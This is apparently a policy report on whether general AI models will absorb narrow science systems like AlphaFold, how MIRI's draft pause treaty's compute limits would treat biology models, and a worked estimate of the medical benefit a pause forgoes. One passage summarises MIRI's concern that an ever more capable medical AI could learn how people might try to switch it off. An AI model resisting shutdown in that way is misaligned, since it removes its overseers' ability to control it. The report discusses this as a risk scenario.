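In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (December 2026), Ouyang disputes the claim that general models are about to make systems like AlphaFold obsolete. Ouyang tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could work out a protein's structure as a human expert would, and checked its written reasoning for signs that it was remembering the answer. Ouyang concludes that such models recall structures rather than reason them out.

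For a biologist, whether a system works on unfamiliar proteins matters more than whether it reasons. AlphaFold doesn't reason like a human expert either, and Chakravarty and colleagues found that some of its successes with fold-switching proteins came from memorised structures. Ouyang's finding is still a reason to doubt that better reasoning alone will make general models good at predicting how proteins fold.

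*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test, in which 12 agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic predicted the structures of targets from CASP16, the 2024 round of the folding contest. The agents could write code but couldn't use other neural networks, such as AlphaFold. With access to databases of known sequences and structures, Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 56.9 out of 100. Without the databases, it averaged 24.1.

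A score of 56.9 is close to the first AlphaFold's average of nearly 60 in 2018, although the targets were different and the agents had six more years of known structures to consult. Most of that performance depends on finding a similar structure to copy. The agents came close to AlphaFold 3 when a close match existed, but got less than half its score when a search found none.

The agents also lacked a good way to recognise their own mistakes. When they had two attempts at a structure, conventional energy calculations picked the more accurate one barely more often than chance. AlphaFold, by contrast, provides confidence scores that are usually reliable.

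### Building a folding system into a language model

Other researchers have tried to give language models this skill directly. *RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026) started with Qwen3-8B, an open chat model from Alibaba. It kept the model's original weights fixed, added about 700 million new ones, and trained these on around 1.6 million protein structures. Training took about three weeks on eight chips.

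RumiFold scored 0.840 on 334 proteins by *TM-score*, an accuracy measure that is 1 for a perfect structure. This is slightly above the 0.832 of SimpleFold, a dedicated folding network with a similar number of trained weights. RumiFold can also answer questions about the proteins in ordinary language.

Narrow systems are still necessary, though. RumiFold processes each protein with ESM-C, a protein language model, and many of its training structures were AlphaFold predictions. The strongest narrow systems are also much more accurate than RumiFold. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested one, OpenDDE, on the same proteins, and it scored 0.938 when it could use related sequences.

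Lu and colleagues found some benefit from putting both skills in one model. RumiFold scored 0.683 at predicting what proteins do, compared with 0.638 for a version that used ESMFold2's internal data instead of learning to fold. This supports the idea that a general model loses information when another system does the folding. RumiFold also beat the best published rival, which scored 0.666. But on proteins less than 50% identical to any in the training set, RumiFold scored 0.508 and the rival 0.511, so its advantage came from proteins more similar to those in the training set.

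Liu and colleagues took a similar approach with Calpha, which connects a Qwen model to a protein encoder and a version of SimpleFold. Passing the information through the language model did not make the structures more accurate than connecting the two narrow parts directly in any of their comparisons, and on longer proteins the results were worse. The added training also reduced Qwen's score on a set of general exam questions from 77.4% to 70.3%. A much larger model may have room for both kinds of knowledge, as Fable 5.2 seems to.

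According to 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026), Tetra-1, a model from the Chinese start-up SimpleX, alternates between reasoning in words and generating structures, and outperformed both AlphaFold 3 and Claude Opus 5.5 on public tests. Independent confirmation would be important, but even a confirmed result would not show that a general model had replaced a narrow one, because Tetra-1 was built for biology.

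### Absorption or operation?

Some argue that general models will take over the work of narrow systems. The best precedent is mathematics, where general models overtook specialised provers at finding strategies for major problems. Tu's test shows that this shift has begun in one part of biology. General models may also be overtaking language models specialised for science. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a test of reasoning about experimental evidence, 24 general models averaged 37.3% and four science-specialised ones averaged 25.0%. However, those four are language models with extra scientific training, so their poor results are weak evidence about systems like AlphaFold or WeatherNext.

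General models may instead continue to operate narrow ones. Horsman expects this because biology is so varied and because companies increasingly train specialised tools on private data that general models can't learn from. Developers are already building narrow systems for agents to use. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) describes Prompteina, which generates protein structures from written instructions. An agent produced designs with higher computed confidence when using Prompteina than when using existing tools, and laboratory tests found binders for GM2A, a target with no previously reported designed binders.

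*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026) reviews 186 papers on nine kinds of data, including proteins, tables and time series, and finds no evidence that language models are generally replacing specialised ones. In several fields, researchers first tried to represent everything as text, found that this lost important structure, and then added a specialised component. RumiFold's protein encoder fits this pattern. Rezaee also cites an experiment in which Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three forecasting systems. The much smaller systems that remained were at least as accurate.

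One person selected the papers in the review, and it appeared in August 2026, before Fable 5.2, so it is better evidence about the past than about the next few years. Proteins may also be unusually easy for general models to handle. A protein sequence is a string of letters, like text, and public databases hold billions of these sequences. A weather analysis is a huge grid of numbers, which a language model can't read nearly as easily.

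Both views could be right for different tasks. General models may absorb skills that they can learn from public text-like data and keep calling narrow systems for the rest. Cost will matter as well as accuracy. Biohub's atlas contains 1.1 billion predicted structures, and even at one cent per prediction, producing it with a general model would cost $11 million. For a job of that size, a slightly less accurate but much cheaper narrow model would be the sensible choice.

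### What evidence would settle it

The most direct test would compare three arrangements on the same targets: a general model working alone, a fixed script running narrow tools, and the general model running those tools. Suppose their hit rates were 10%, 20% and 30%. Giving the model the tools would then add 20 percentage points to its hit rate, and using the model instead of the script to run them would add 10. If a later model scored 30% both with and without the tools, it could do by itself what the earlier model needed them for.

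To be convincing, such a test would need proteins whose structures are not yet public and that have no close known relatives, because a model could otherwise do well by recalling known structures or copying from similar proteins. Repeating the test with each new general model would show whether the gap was closing. Each repeat would also have to include the latest narrow tools, since otherwise general models would seem to be catching up when they were only approaching the performance of outdated tools.

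Usage data could answer the economic question. Two tools are substitutes if people use one less when the other improves, and complements if they use it more. Fable 5.2 improved greatly on protein sequences, so researchers could use difference-in-differences to estimate whether adopting it led laboratories to run protein language models more or less often. They would have to count runs started by agents as well as by people. Otherwise, a laboratory whose agents ran the narrow tools might appear to have stopped using them.

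## Which of these systems would a frontier pause stop?

The most detailed proposal for a pause would stop every new general model near the frontier but allow AlphaFold, weather models and most other narrow systems. It would also ban training runs as large as those that produced two biology models, Evo 2 and the biggest version of ESM3, unless officials granted an exemption. Other proposals set the limit on training compute high enough to allow both, but a limit of 10^26 FLOP would also have allowed most of this year's Claude models.

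### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

The detailed proposal is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. It sorts training runs by how much computing they use.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
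| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

Post-training here includes any further training of a model that already existed when the treaty took effect. The lower limit exists because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many have public weights, so governments can't stop people from running them, but they can prevent large changes, which require a big cluster of chips.

For a run in the middle band, the developer must submit all the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and must approve the run in writing after checking that it uses only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body can then ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

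To enforce these rules, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Running efficiently, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A small laboratory could therefore secretly break the approval rule, but would find it hard to break the ban.

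The agreement also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise make a fixed limit ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using only 10^24 FLOP in a little over four years. The draft therefore restricts work on better ways to train general models, on training spread across many sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. It permits and encourages research on specific applications, including diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science and climate modelling.

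Models trained for permitted research must still stay within the compute limits, which apply whatever a model is for. A separate clause lets the technical body make exceptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles, safety evaluations and other activities its director considers safe. An exception can allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or make approval the default for runs in the middle band. But the technical body doesn't have to grant an exception, and the United States and China can each veto one.

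### Where the scientific systems fall

Developers of narrow systems often don't publish their training compute, so some of it has to be estimated. *ProtModernBERT* (2026), a paper on efficient protein models, uses the standard rule for language models:

*training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens*

A token is one unit of the training data, such as an amino acid or a DNA letter. The largest Evo 2 model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which gives 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

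*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) attributes 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version of ESM3, a protein model, which has 1.4 billion parameters. That looks like a mistake because, by the rule above, the smallest version would have had to go through its 771 billion tokens about 165 times to use that much compute, while the largest, with 98 billion parameters, would have needed just over two passes.

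The rule doesn't suit AlphaFold or weather models, but we can roughly estimate their training compute from their hardware and training time. AlphaFold 2 trained for about 11 days on 128 processor cores, which could have done at most 7.5 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. GraphCast trained for about four weeks on 32 newer processors, so it used at most 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Training a model like AlphaFold 3 takes about 11 days on 128 graphics chips. At a third of the chips' top speed, that comes to 1–4 × 10^22 FLOP, depending on the type of chip.

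| System | Class | Training compute (FLOP) | Same run under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 150 million parameters | Domain foundation model | About 10^21 | No approval needed |
| AlphaFold 2 | Narrow | At most 7.5 × 10^21 | No approval needed |
| GraphCast | Narrow | At most 2 × 10^22 | Near the approval line |
| AlphaFold 3 | Narrow | About 1–4 × 10^22 | Approval |
| ESMC 6B | Domain foundation model | 2.37 × 10^23 | Approval |
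| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Domain foundation model | About 6 × 10^23 | Approval |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Domain foundation model | 1.07 × 10^24 | Banned unless exempt |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Domain foundation model | About 2.2 × 10^24 | Banned unless exempt |
| gpt-oss-120B | General | About 5 × 10^24 | Banned |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | General | Below 10^26 | Banned |

The ESMC figure comes from the model card for Biohub's *ESMC*. Even the smallest version, with 300 million parameters, took 1.26 × 10^22 FLOP to train and would have needed approval. ESMFold2 would have depended on approval for ESMC 6B, because Biohub built it on that model.

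The largest biology models slightly exceed the ban's training limit. A training run 7% shorter would have kept ESM3 under it. People could keep using both models, since the ban covers new training, but a pause without exemptions would prevent their successors.

Most biology models use far less compute. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* catalogues 1,196 models released since September 2024. Where estimates exist, training compute ranges from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. About one model in five was adapted from an existing one, most often a version of ESM-2, and adapting a model usually takes much less compute than training one from scratch.

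These figures mostly cover a single final run. The treaty also counts large searches in which developers train many versions to find the best settings. If AlphaFold 2's developers had trained even two or three versions at full scale, they would probably have needed approval.

Narrow systems are also growing. Epoch AI found that training compute had been rising 3.7-fold a year since 2021 for the largest protein language models, and 2.2-fold a year since 2022 for the largest specialised models, such as AlphaFold. If a specialised model now takes 4 × 10^22 FLOP, its successors would reach the ban's threshold in about four years at the 2.2-fold rate. That rate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.1-fold to 7.4-fold. Still, MIRI's halt could last for decades, so an exemption that affects only two models today could later affect much of the field.

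How much biology would lose without larger training runs depends on whether they produce better models. Epoch AI thinks biological models are limited mainly by the amount and quality of data rather than by compute. If that is right, a biologist who couldn't train a successor to Evo 2 might get much of the same benefit from a smaller model trained on better data.

### What a higher ceiling would allow

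A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed both Evo 2 and ESM3 without an exemption, but it would have stopped most leading general models of early 2025. According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), about 30 public models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by April of that year, two of them with more than 10^26.

A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP probably would not amount to a pause. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on how the company's models had improved (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new records. Anthropic could have trained all of those models under the ceiling.

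The strongest models may have used more compute. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods could now produce an equally good model with 10^26 FLOP. This is an outsider's estimate, and Nesov had just halved an earlier one for a different Claude model because of Kaplan's statement. If the estimate is roughly right, a 10^26 FLOP ceiling would limit general models to about the level of Fable 5.0, which is well above the level of any model in the trials of medical advice.

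backslashN calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that work by tracking compute, since a smaller hidden cluster could train a dangerous model. The natural response is a lower ceiling, and lower ceilings are the ones that catch biology models.

A pause may also have to lower its compute ceiling over time if methods keep improving. By contrast, Epoch AI points out that ordinary regulation must either raise its thresholds or cope with more and more models. If the research restrictions failed and the 10^24 ceiling dropped threefold each year to compensate, it would reach the training compute of ESMC 6B in about 16 months and that of AlphaFold 3 in three to four years. Scientists who want large narrow models would therefore benefit if the restrictions on general AI research worked.

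The limit on post-training matters separately because post-training alone can make a model more capable. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same score on the test Anthropic uses for pre-training, yet rose from 130 to 140 points on its index of abilities. The gain came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP would rule out the largest efforts of this kind on existing models but leave room for smaller scientific adaptations, such as RumiFold, the chat model trained for three weeks on eight chips to fold proteins.

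Aguirre would rely less on compute. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP for training, about 450 times the compute used to train Evo 2, and a limit of 10^20 FLOP per second for running a model, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s. But below those ceilings, the rules depend on how strong a system is in three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system strong in only one, such as AlphaFold, needs no permission for training. A system strong in two must be registered. The developer of a system strong in all three needs approval for a safety plan before training, and must show before release that the system is controllable and that the risk of major harm is acceptably low.

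This scheme would treat different scientific uses of a general model differently. A model that answers a biologist's questions is strong in generality and intelligence, while agents like those that searched DNA databases for 21.5 hours without human input come much closer to having all three properties. The drawback is that somebody has to judge how general or autonomous a system is, and developers would dispute the answer. Counting operations is cruder but leaves less to argue about. (The researcher Beren Millidge's idea of pausing only research on self-improving AI would draw the line elsewhere again.)

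### Telling a biology run from a general one

An exemption for narrow systems is only useful if inspectors can recognise such systems, and often they can. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would see the training data. Evo 2 should be easy to recognise as narrow, because a model trained only on DNA sequences can't write software or persuade anyone.

But classifying systems is harder in law than in ordinary speech. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that ESM3 meets the European Union's definition of a general-purpose model because it handles the sequence, structure and function of proteins. Epoch AI's database also lists ESM3 and Evo 2 as "general-purpose", alongside frontier language models. A treaty that exempted "narrow" AI without defining it could easily fail to exempt the biology models it was meant to protect.

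Models trained on both biological data and ordinary text are the hardest to classify. A company could add a large collection of protein sequences to a general training run, as Anthropic appears to have done with Claude, and apply for a medical exemption. No particular share of biological data makes a general model a medical one, so inspectors would do better to test partly trained copies for abilities the exemption doesn't cover, such as programming, and stop the run if those abilities appear. MIRI's draft gives the technical body the powers to do this.

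A pause would probably hinder theorem provers more than other narrow systems. Many start from a general language model, so their training would count as post-training and fall under the lower limit. A pause could also restrict research on methods for improving provers, because the same methods can improve a general model's reasoning. Provers are trained largely on mathematics and code, which is close to what a pause is meant to keep out of powerful models.

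Regulators might also see large biology models as more dangerous than other narrow systems. In 2023 a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, out of concern that someone could use one to design a pathogen. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* notes that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model, exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of six. Epoch AI found documented safeguards against such misuse in only 1.4% of biological models other than frontier language models. A director deciding whether to exempt the next Evo would have to weigh this risk, although it has little to do with superintelligence.

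### Would a medical AI stay narrow?

MIRI itself doubts that a narrow exemption would stay safe however capable the exempted systems became. Its *A Note on AI for Medicine and Biotech* argues that "the facts in medicine are shadows cast by a larger world". Some medical problems benefit from general intelligence, so a system that developers keep making better at medicine will eventually become smarter in general. It could then work out things nobody taught it, including how to program and how people might try to switch it off.

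The note says that some subjects, including programming, AI research and human psychology, make an AI dangerous sooner than medicine does, and it doesn't conclude that all medical AI is dangerous. It also sketches a cautious approach in which developers would use a weak AI to extract medical facts from research papers into a special-purpose language, then train a second system on those facts alone. The second system would never read the papers themselves, because they reveal a good deal about the people who wrote them. MIRI thinks such a project might find cures for cancer and many disorders of old age before the first warning sign, but it would trust very few people to run one and would prefer that nobody tried.

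The record of narrow systems so far contains no example of the drift that MIRI describes. Structure predictors became far more accurate without acquiring any unrelated skill. But AlphaFold's task can be learned from sequences and structures, without understanding people or planning ahead, so its record is weak evidence about systems that reason over the whole of medicine.

The argument matters most for the medical problems where better AI would help most, such as choosing better drug targets. That means combining evidence from genetics, clinical records and a vast, unreliable literature. Nobody has shown whether this takes general reasoning or whether larger models of cells and proteins would be enough. If it takes general reasoning, the systems that could do most for patients are also the hardest to exempt safely. A narrow exemption could preserve much more of the benefit if the larger specialized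 models are enough.

### Indirect effects on exempt work

Even if a pause exempted narrow systems perfectly, its effects on the rest of the field would still reach them. For example, it could both help and hurt their access to chips. Companies that stopped training frontier models would have spare chips, which could make computing cheaper for scientists. The gain would be limited, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and they would still need much of their share to run existing models.

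Chips could become scarcer over a longer pause. MIRI's draft restricts research on better AI chips and allows the United States and China to limit how many are made each year, with room for replacements and "modest expansion for approved applications". It also counts every supercomputer as a cluster that needs monitoring, probably including those that run physics-based weather forecasts. Inspectors could slow the connections between chips so that the chips could run a model but not train one. That would also block exempt training, so narrow projects would need separate facilities. If inspectors couldn't verify what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch them off.

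A pause's effect on funding is harder to predict. Universities build most of the biology models in Epoch AI's database, but companies are far more prominent among the 72 that it considers notable. Google developed both AlphaFold and WeatherNext, and could afford to continue such work during a pause. Other companies might cut this work if investors lost interest in AI, or expand it because it was the only kind of AI still allowed to grow. Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs several million dollars, which a large charity such as Biohub could afford.

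A pause would also free skilled people. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, and some of them would presumably move into science. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, is a precedent. But the treaty would make the move less comfortable, because governments could interview these researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations whose projects resembled restricted research.

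Losing techniques borrowed from general AI may be the most serious effect, and the slowest to appear. AlphaFold 2 borrowed from language models, and ProtModernBERT adapts a more recent language-model design to proteins. If research on training general models stopped, biologists would eventually run out of new methods to borrow. Their own inventions could also count as restricted research. For example, a more efficient way to process long stretches of DNA could be restricted because it might work just as well on long documents. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP that used such a method would have to wait until the method was on the approved list.

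The effect of a pause on hybrid systems is also uncertain. A laboratory could keep connecting today's general models to better narrow tools, and the draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes techniques such as prompting, which don't change a model's weights. But the commentary on the research restrictions would prohibit advances in inference algorithms. Some of the gains scientists could otherwise get from existing models during a pause might therefore be illegal, depending on where the technical body drew the line between permitted techniques and prohibited advances in inference.

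## How much scientific and medical benefit would a pause forgo?

Nobody can reliably estimate how much benefit a pause would forgo, because most of it depends on what future general models would do for medicine. A calculation with invented numbers still shows which disagreements matter.

### Adding up the loss

The loss is the difference between two futures, added up over every field and every year in which they differ:

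*loss = sum over fields and years of (benefit without the pause − benefit with it)*

The years counted include the catch-up period after the pause ends. People would keep using today's models with or without a pause, so the loss includes only what newer models would have added.

In storm warning, nearly all the gains from AI come from narrow systems, while in choosing drug targets most would come from new general models. Suppose that without a pause, AI progress in each field would save 1,000 lives in the first year, 2,000 in the second, and so on. A pause would slow this growth a little in storm warning and a lot in choosing drug targets.

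| Field | Growth per year without a pause | Growth per year during a pause | Shortfall added each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm warning | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Drug targets | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

In the first year of the pause, the two fields together save 900 fewer lives than they would have without it. In the fifth year, they save 4,500 fewer. If the pause then ends and the fields take five more years to catch up, the total loss is 900 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1), or 22,500 lives. That is a quarter of the 90,000 lives that AI progress would have saved over those nine years. Drug targets account for 20,000 of the loss, although the two fields were equally valuable at the start.

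Changing one input at a time gives these totals:

| Change | Lives lost |
|---|---|
| None | 22,500 |
| New general models add a tenth as much to drug targets | 4,500 |
| New general models add ten times as much to drug targets | 202,500 |
| Two-year pause and two-year catch-up | 3,600 |
| Ten-year pause and ten-year catch-up | 90,000 |
| Immediate catch-up | 13,500 |
| Ten-year catch-up | 33,750 |
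| New general models add nothing to storm warning | 20,000 |

Doubling the length of the pause quadruples the loss, because the shortfall grows larger and lasts longer. A halt of several decades, which MIRI's draft treaty allows, could therefore cause a far larger loss than any in the table. But governments can choose how long to pause. For a pause of up to ten years, the estimate depends most on how much new general models would add to the field they lead, and a tenfold error in either direction is realistic given how widely forecasts differ.

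### Benefits delayed and benefits lost

In the example, every drug arrives eventually, so the science is only delayed, but the 22,500 people who die in the meantime lose any benefit the drugs could have given them. A patient with two years to live can't regard a five-year delay as minor, though someone who cares mainly about the state of medicine in 2100 reasonably can.

Assuming a catch-up is also optimistic. Closing the gap in five years would require the gains in drug targets to grow by 1,800 lives a year after the pause, nearly twice the normal rate. If growth only returned to normal, the two fields would stay 4,500 lives a year behind, adding 45,000 deaths every decade until the original path levels off.

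Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively once the pause ended. Science would catch up sooner, but the risk that motivated the pause could be greater than before. He also worries that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, in which case the delayed benefits would never arrive. Some benefits would be lost even in a short pause, such as a vaccine for a pandemic that began and ended during it.

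Much of the medical loss from a pause would take years to reach patients. New drugs spend about ten years in trials and review, so the drugs delayed by a pause starting in 2027 would mostly have reached patients in the late 2030s or later.

### The case that the loss is small

The medical gains with the best evidence so far have come from narrow systems, which helped radiologists find more breast cancers and suggested a drug that reduced COVID-19 deaths. A government freeze on general models at the start of 2024 would have forgone a great deal of progress in mathematics but little measured benefit to patients.

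Demis Hassabis, whose company built AlphaFold, has said he would have preferred AI to develop more slowly. According to the blog essay *Do Not Disturb My Circles*, he wanted AI to stay "in the lab for longer" while researchers did more work like AlphaFold and perhaps cured cancer. In an interview with Cleo Abram, he described his ideal as a careful, CERN-like scientific effort on the last stages of general AI, which might have taken a decade or two longer.

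This is good evidence that a leading builder of both kinds of system thinks narrow ones could have delivered a lot in the meantime, but it isn't an endorsement of a pause now. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an account of Hassabis's October interview with the Wall Street Journal, reports that he opposes current AI bills because he thinks regulating something people don't yet understand will almost certainly produce bad rules. He also argued that the best way to win the public over to AI is for it to cure serious diseases.

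Beren Millidge goes further and argues that a pause could speed science up, at least for a while. In September 2026 he proposed stopping only the work that could lead AI to improve itself, such as automated AI research and chip design. Companies could still train models for biology, materials or mathematics, and could use the money, chips and people they now devote to self-improvement for that work. Without a pause, he expects the leading companies to outbid everyone else for chips, leaving scientists with very little computing power. He accepts that science would eventually be less advanced under a pause than it would have been with unrestricted AI.

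His proposal is much narrower than a frontier pause, and he concedes that it would be harder to enforce. Inspectors would have to check the data and exercises in every large training run, and companies would argue that training on AI research also helps with biology. But he thinks science could gain even under a strict cap on compute. He guesses that a frontier model's biological abilities would improve by a factor of 10 to 100 if developers spent its whole budget on biology.

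That guess is hard to test because "ability" has no natural unit. A factor of 10 to 100 is plausible for inputs, since if biology gets between 1% and 10% of a general model's training, devoting all of the training to biology would give it 10 to 100 times as much. Results usually improve far less than inputs increase. If each tenfold increase in training cut a model's errors by 20%, a hundredfold increase would cut them by 36%.

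Extra training in the life sciences left GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with about 17% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's test about laboratory protocols, which is the closest we have to a direct comparison. A full frontier run could bring a bigger gain, since the extra training was presumably much smaller. But a larger training budget wouldn't fix the shortage of good data that Epoch AI sees as the main limit on biological models.

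Tu's protein test is more favourable to Millidge. Claude Fable 5.2, which seems to have been trained on protein sequences, scored about 16 times as high as GPT-6 Astra, so large gains are possible on particular tasks that developers had neglected. But Fable 5.2 is also among the best general models, so Anthropic got this gain by adding data, without having to give up the model's other abilities. A tenfold improvement across biology looks unlikely. A tenfold increase in useful discoveries looks even less likely, because each discovery still needs experiments.

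Millidge's conclusion would hold with less than a factor of ten, however. In the worked example, a doubling would be enough. Storm warning would make up for the whole loss in drug targets if its gains during the pause grew by 1,800 lives a year instead of 900, and the lead then faded over the same five years. The doubling would have to be in lives saved rather than test scores, and spare money might not achieve it. *Do Not Disturb My Circles* puts the cost of training AlphaFold 2 at around $1 million, which a company like Google could already have afforded many times over. The essay argues that chatbots drew people's attention away from science, and a pause could return some of it.

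### The case that the loss is large

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, expects AlphaFold to matter much less to human health than general agents that can replace workers in many jobs. He argues that medicine depends on the rest of the economy. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners depended on industries that didn't exist yet, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. For the same reason, he doubts that better medical AI alone could cure cancer or reverse ageing.

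Barnett also thinks the benefits and dangers of general agents can't be separated, because an agent that can do almost any job is both the most useful and the hardest to control. If he is right, a pause that exempts narrow systems would still forgo most of the benefit.

The MRI example makes a strong case that medical research is not enough by itself. It gives less reason to expect fast results from general agents, because somebody would still have to build the plants, factories and hospitals. Today's agents would also remain available during a pause, and the example doesn't show how much of the work requires better ones.

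The most influential forecast of a large benefit comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In a 2024 essay that Agrawal and colleagues quote, he predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50–100 years of progress in biology into 5–10 years, roughly a tenfold acceleration. If that acceleration would otherwise have begun immediately, a five-year pause would end with medicine about 45 years of ordinary progress behind where it could have been. The discoveries would arrive only five years late, but each year of delay would forgo about ten times as much progress as it does at today's pace.

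*A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, an essay on AI and scientific institutions, reports that in February 2026 Amodei was 90% confident of having "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining 10% to disruptions such as a geopolitical crisis, and the other half to the possibility that AI's skill at tasks with checkable answers won't fully carry over to tasks without them. His forecast is meant to allow for the limits that slow experiments, scarce data and regulation place on what intelligence can do.

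Agrawal and colleagues point out that optimism helps people who run AI companies raise money. They contrast Amodei with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that AI would raise GDP by no more than 0.9% over ten years. Acemoglu left out any transformation of science because he thought such large advances were unlikely within the decade. That assumption has already failed in mathematics, but neither man's forecast has been properly tested in medicine. The gap between the two forecasts is much wider than the tenfold range in the worked example.

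Senator Bernie Sanders called for an AI pause, citing among other things a Stanford team's use of AI to design new viruses. In August 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a more immediate objection to a pause, *Senator Sanders’ Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues* (Londoño, 2026). Londoño replies that these viruses attack bacteria, including bacteria that had become resistant to a natural virus. They might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't, and Londoño argues that a pause would stop such breakthroughs.

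That depends on what designed the viruses, which Londoño doesn't mention. The most likely tool is a genome model like those in the Evo family, and most of those are small enough to stay below even a strict cap. His other examples include software that finds potholes and technology for small farms, which people could keep using during a pause. The objection works against a halt to all AI but is much weaker against a halt to frontier training.

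The number of deaths is harder to estimate. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If new general models led to medicines that prevented only 1% of those deaths, delaying the medicines by five years would result in about 3.1 million more deaths. A pause could forgo only a small share of all medical progress and still be among the deadliest policies a government ever adopted.

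### Does the past record predict the future loss?

The argument that a pause would forgo little scientific and medical benefit is based on extrapolating from what general models have contributed so far. That extrapolation fails if general models are improving much faster than narrow systems.

Suppose narrow systems provide 90% of this year's benefit and general models 10%. If the narrow contribution grows by 20% a year and the general one doubles each year, general models will provide 34% of the annual benefit after three years and 59% after five. A pause that held their contribution at its starting level would then forgo 57% of the annual benefit after five years. An estimate based on the starting shares would put the loss at 10% at most.

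Something similar happened in mathematics, where the best AI results at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad came from specialised provers, and two years later general models were proving famous conjectures. A forecast based on the 2024 results would have badly underestimated how much progress in mathematics a pause would forgo. Claude's rise on Tu's protein test was just as abrupt.

But these are improvements in ability, and benefits to patients follow much more slowly. AlphaFold 2 won its contest in 2020, and economists still haven't found a clear effect on early drug research. If discoveries by general models take as long to reach patients, those models' share of the health benefit in 2031 will partly depend on what they could do in 2025. So the past record is a fairly good guide to how long the benefits will take, but not to which systems will matter most.

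*A Second Industrial Enlightenment* also gives some reason to doubt that medicine will follow mathematics. It cites Kosmos, an autonomous research system from 2025, and reports that 85% of the system's statements about data analysis were accurate, compared with 58% of its interpretations of the results. Newer models would surely do better at both, but checking an interpretation is still expensive, so developers have less to train on. General models have done much less for patients than for mathematics, so Amodei's 5% for this problem looks too low.

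### Comparing the loss with the risk

A pause is meant to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, so the lives lost to delayed medicines have to be compared with the lives saved by that reduction. The simplest way is to count deaths among the 8 billion or so people now alive. The 3.1 million lives in the 1% example equal the expected deaths from a 0.04% chance of human extinction. A five-year pause would therefore save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. If the delayed medicines would have prevented 10% of all deaths, the pause would have to reduce the risk by about 0.4 points.

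These numbers are small compared with the risks that supporters of a pause have in mind. They also leave out future generations, which makes the case for a pause look weaker than many people think it is. But the comparison omits the wealth that AI might create and the decades of extra life people might gain if AI could reverse ageing, both of which count against a pause. Two economic models try to include these benefits.

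Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers a society that must decide whether to adopt an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but might immediately kill everyone. The highest risk worth taking is

*1 − (expected welfare without the AI ÷ expected welfare if the AI proves safe)*

The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called gamma. When gamma is about 1, becoming much richer remains very attractive. When it is 2 or more, people in rich countries already have most of the well-being that money can buy. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of extinction.

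| Gamma | AI only speeds up growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
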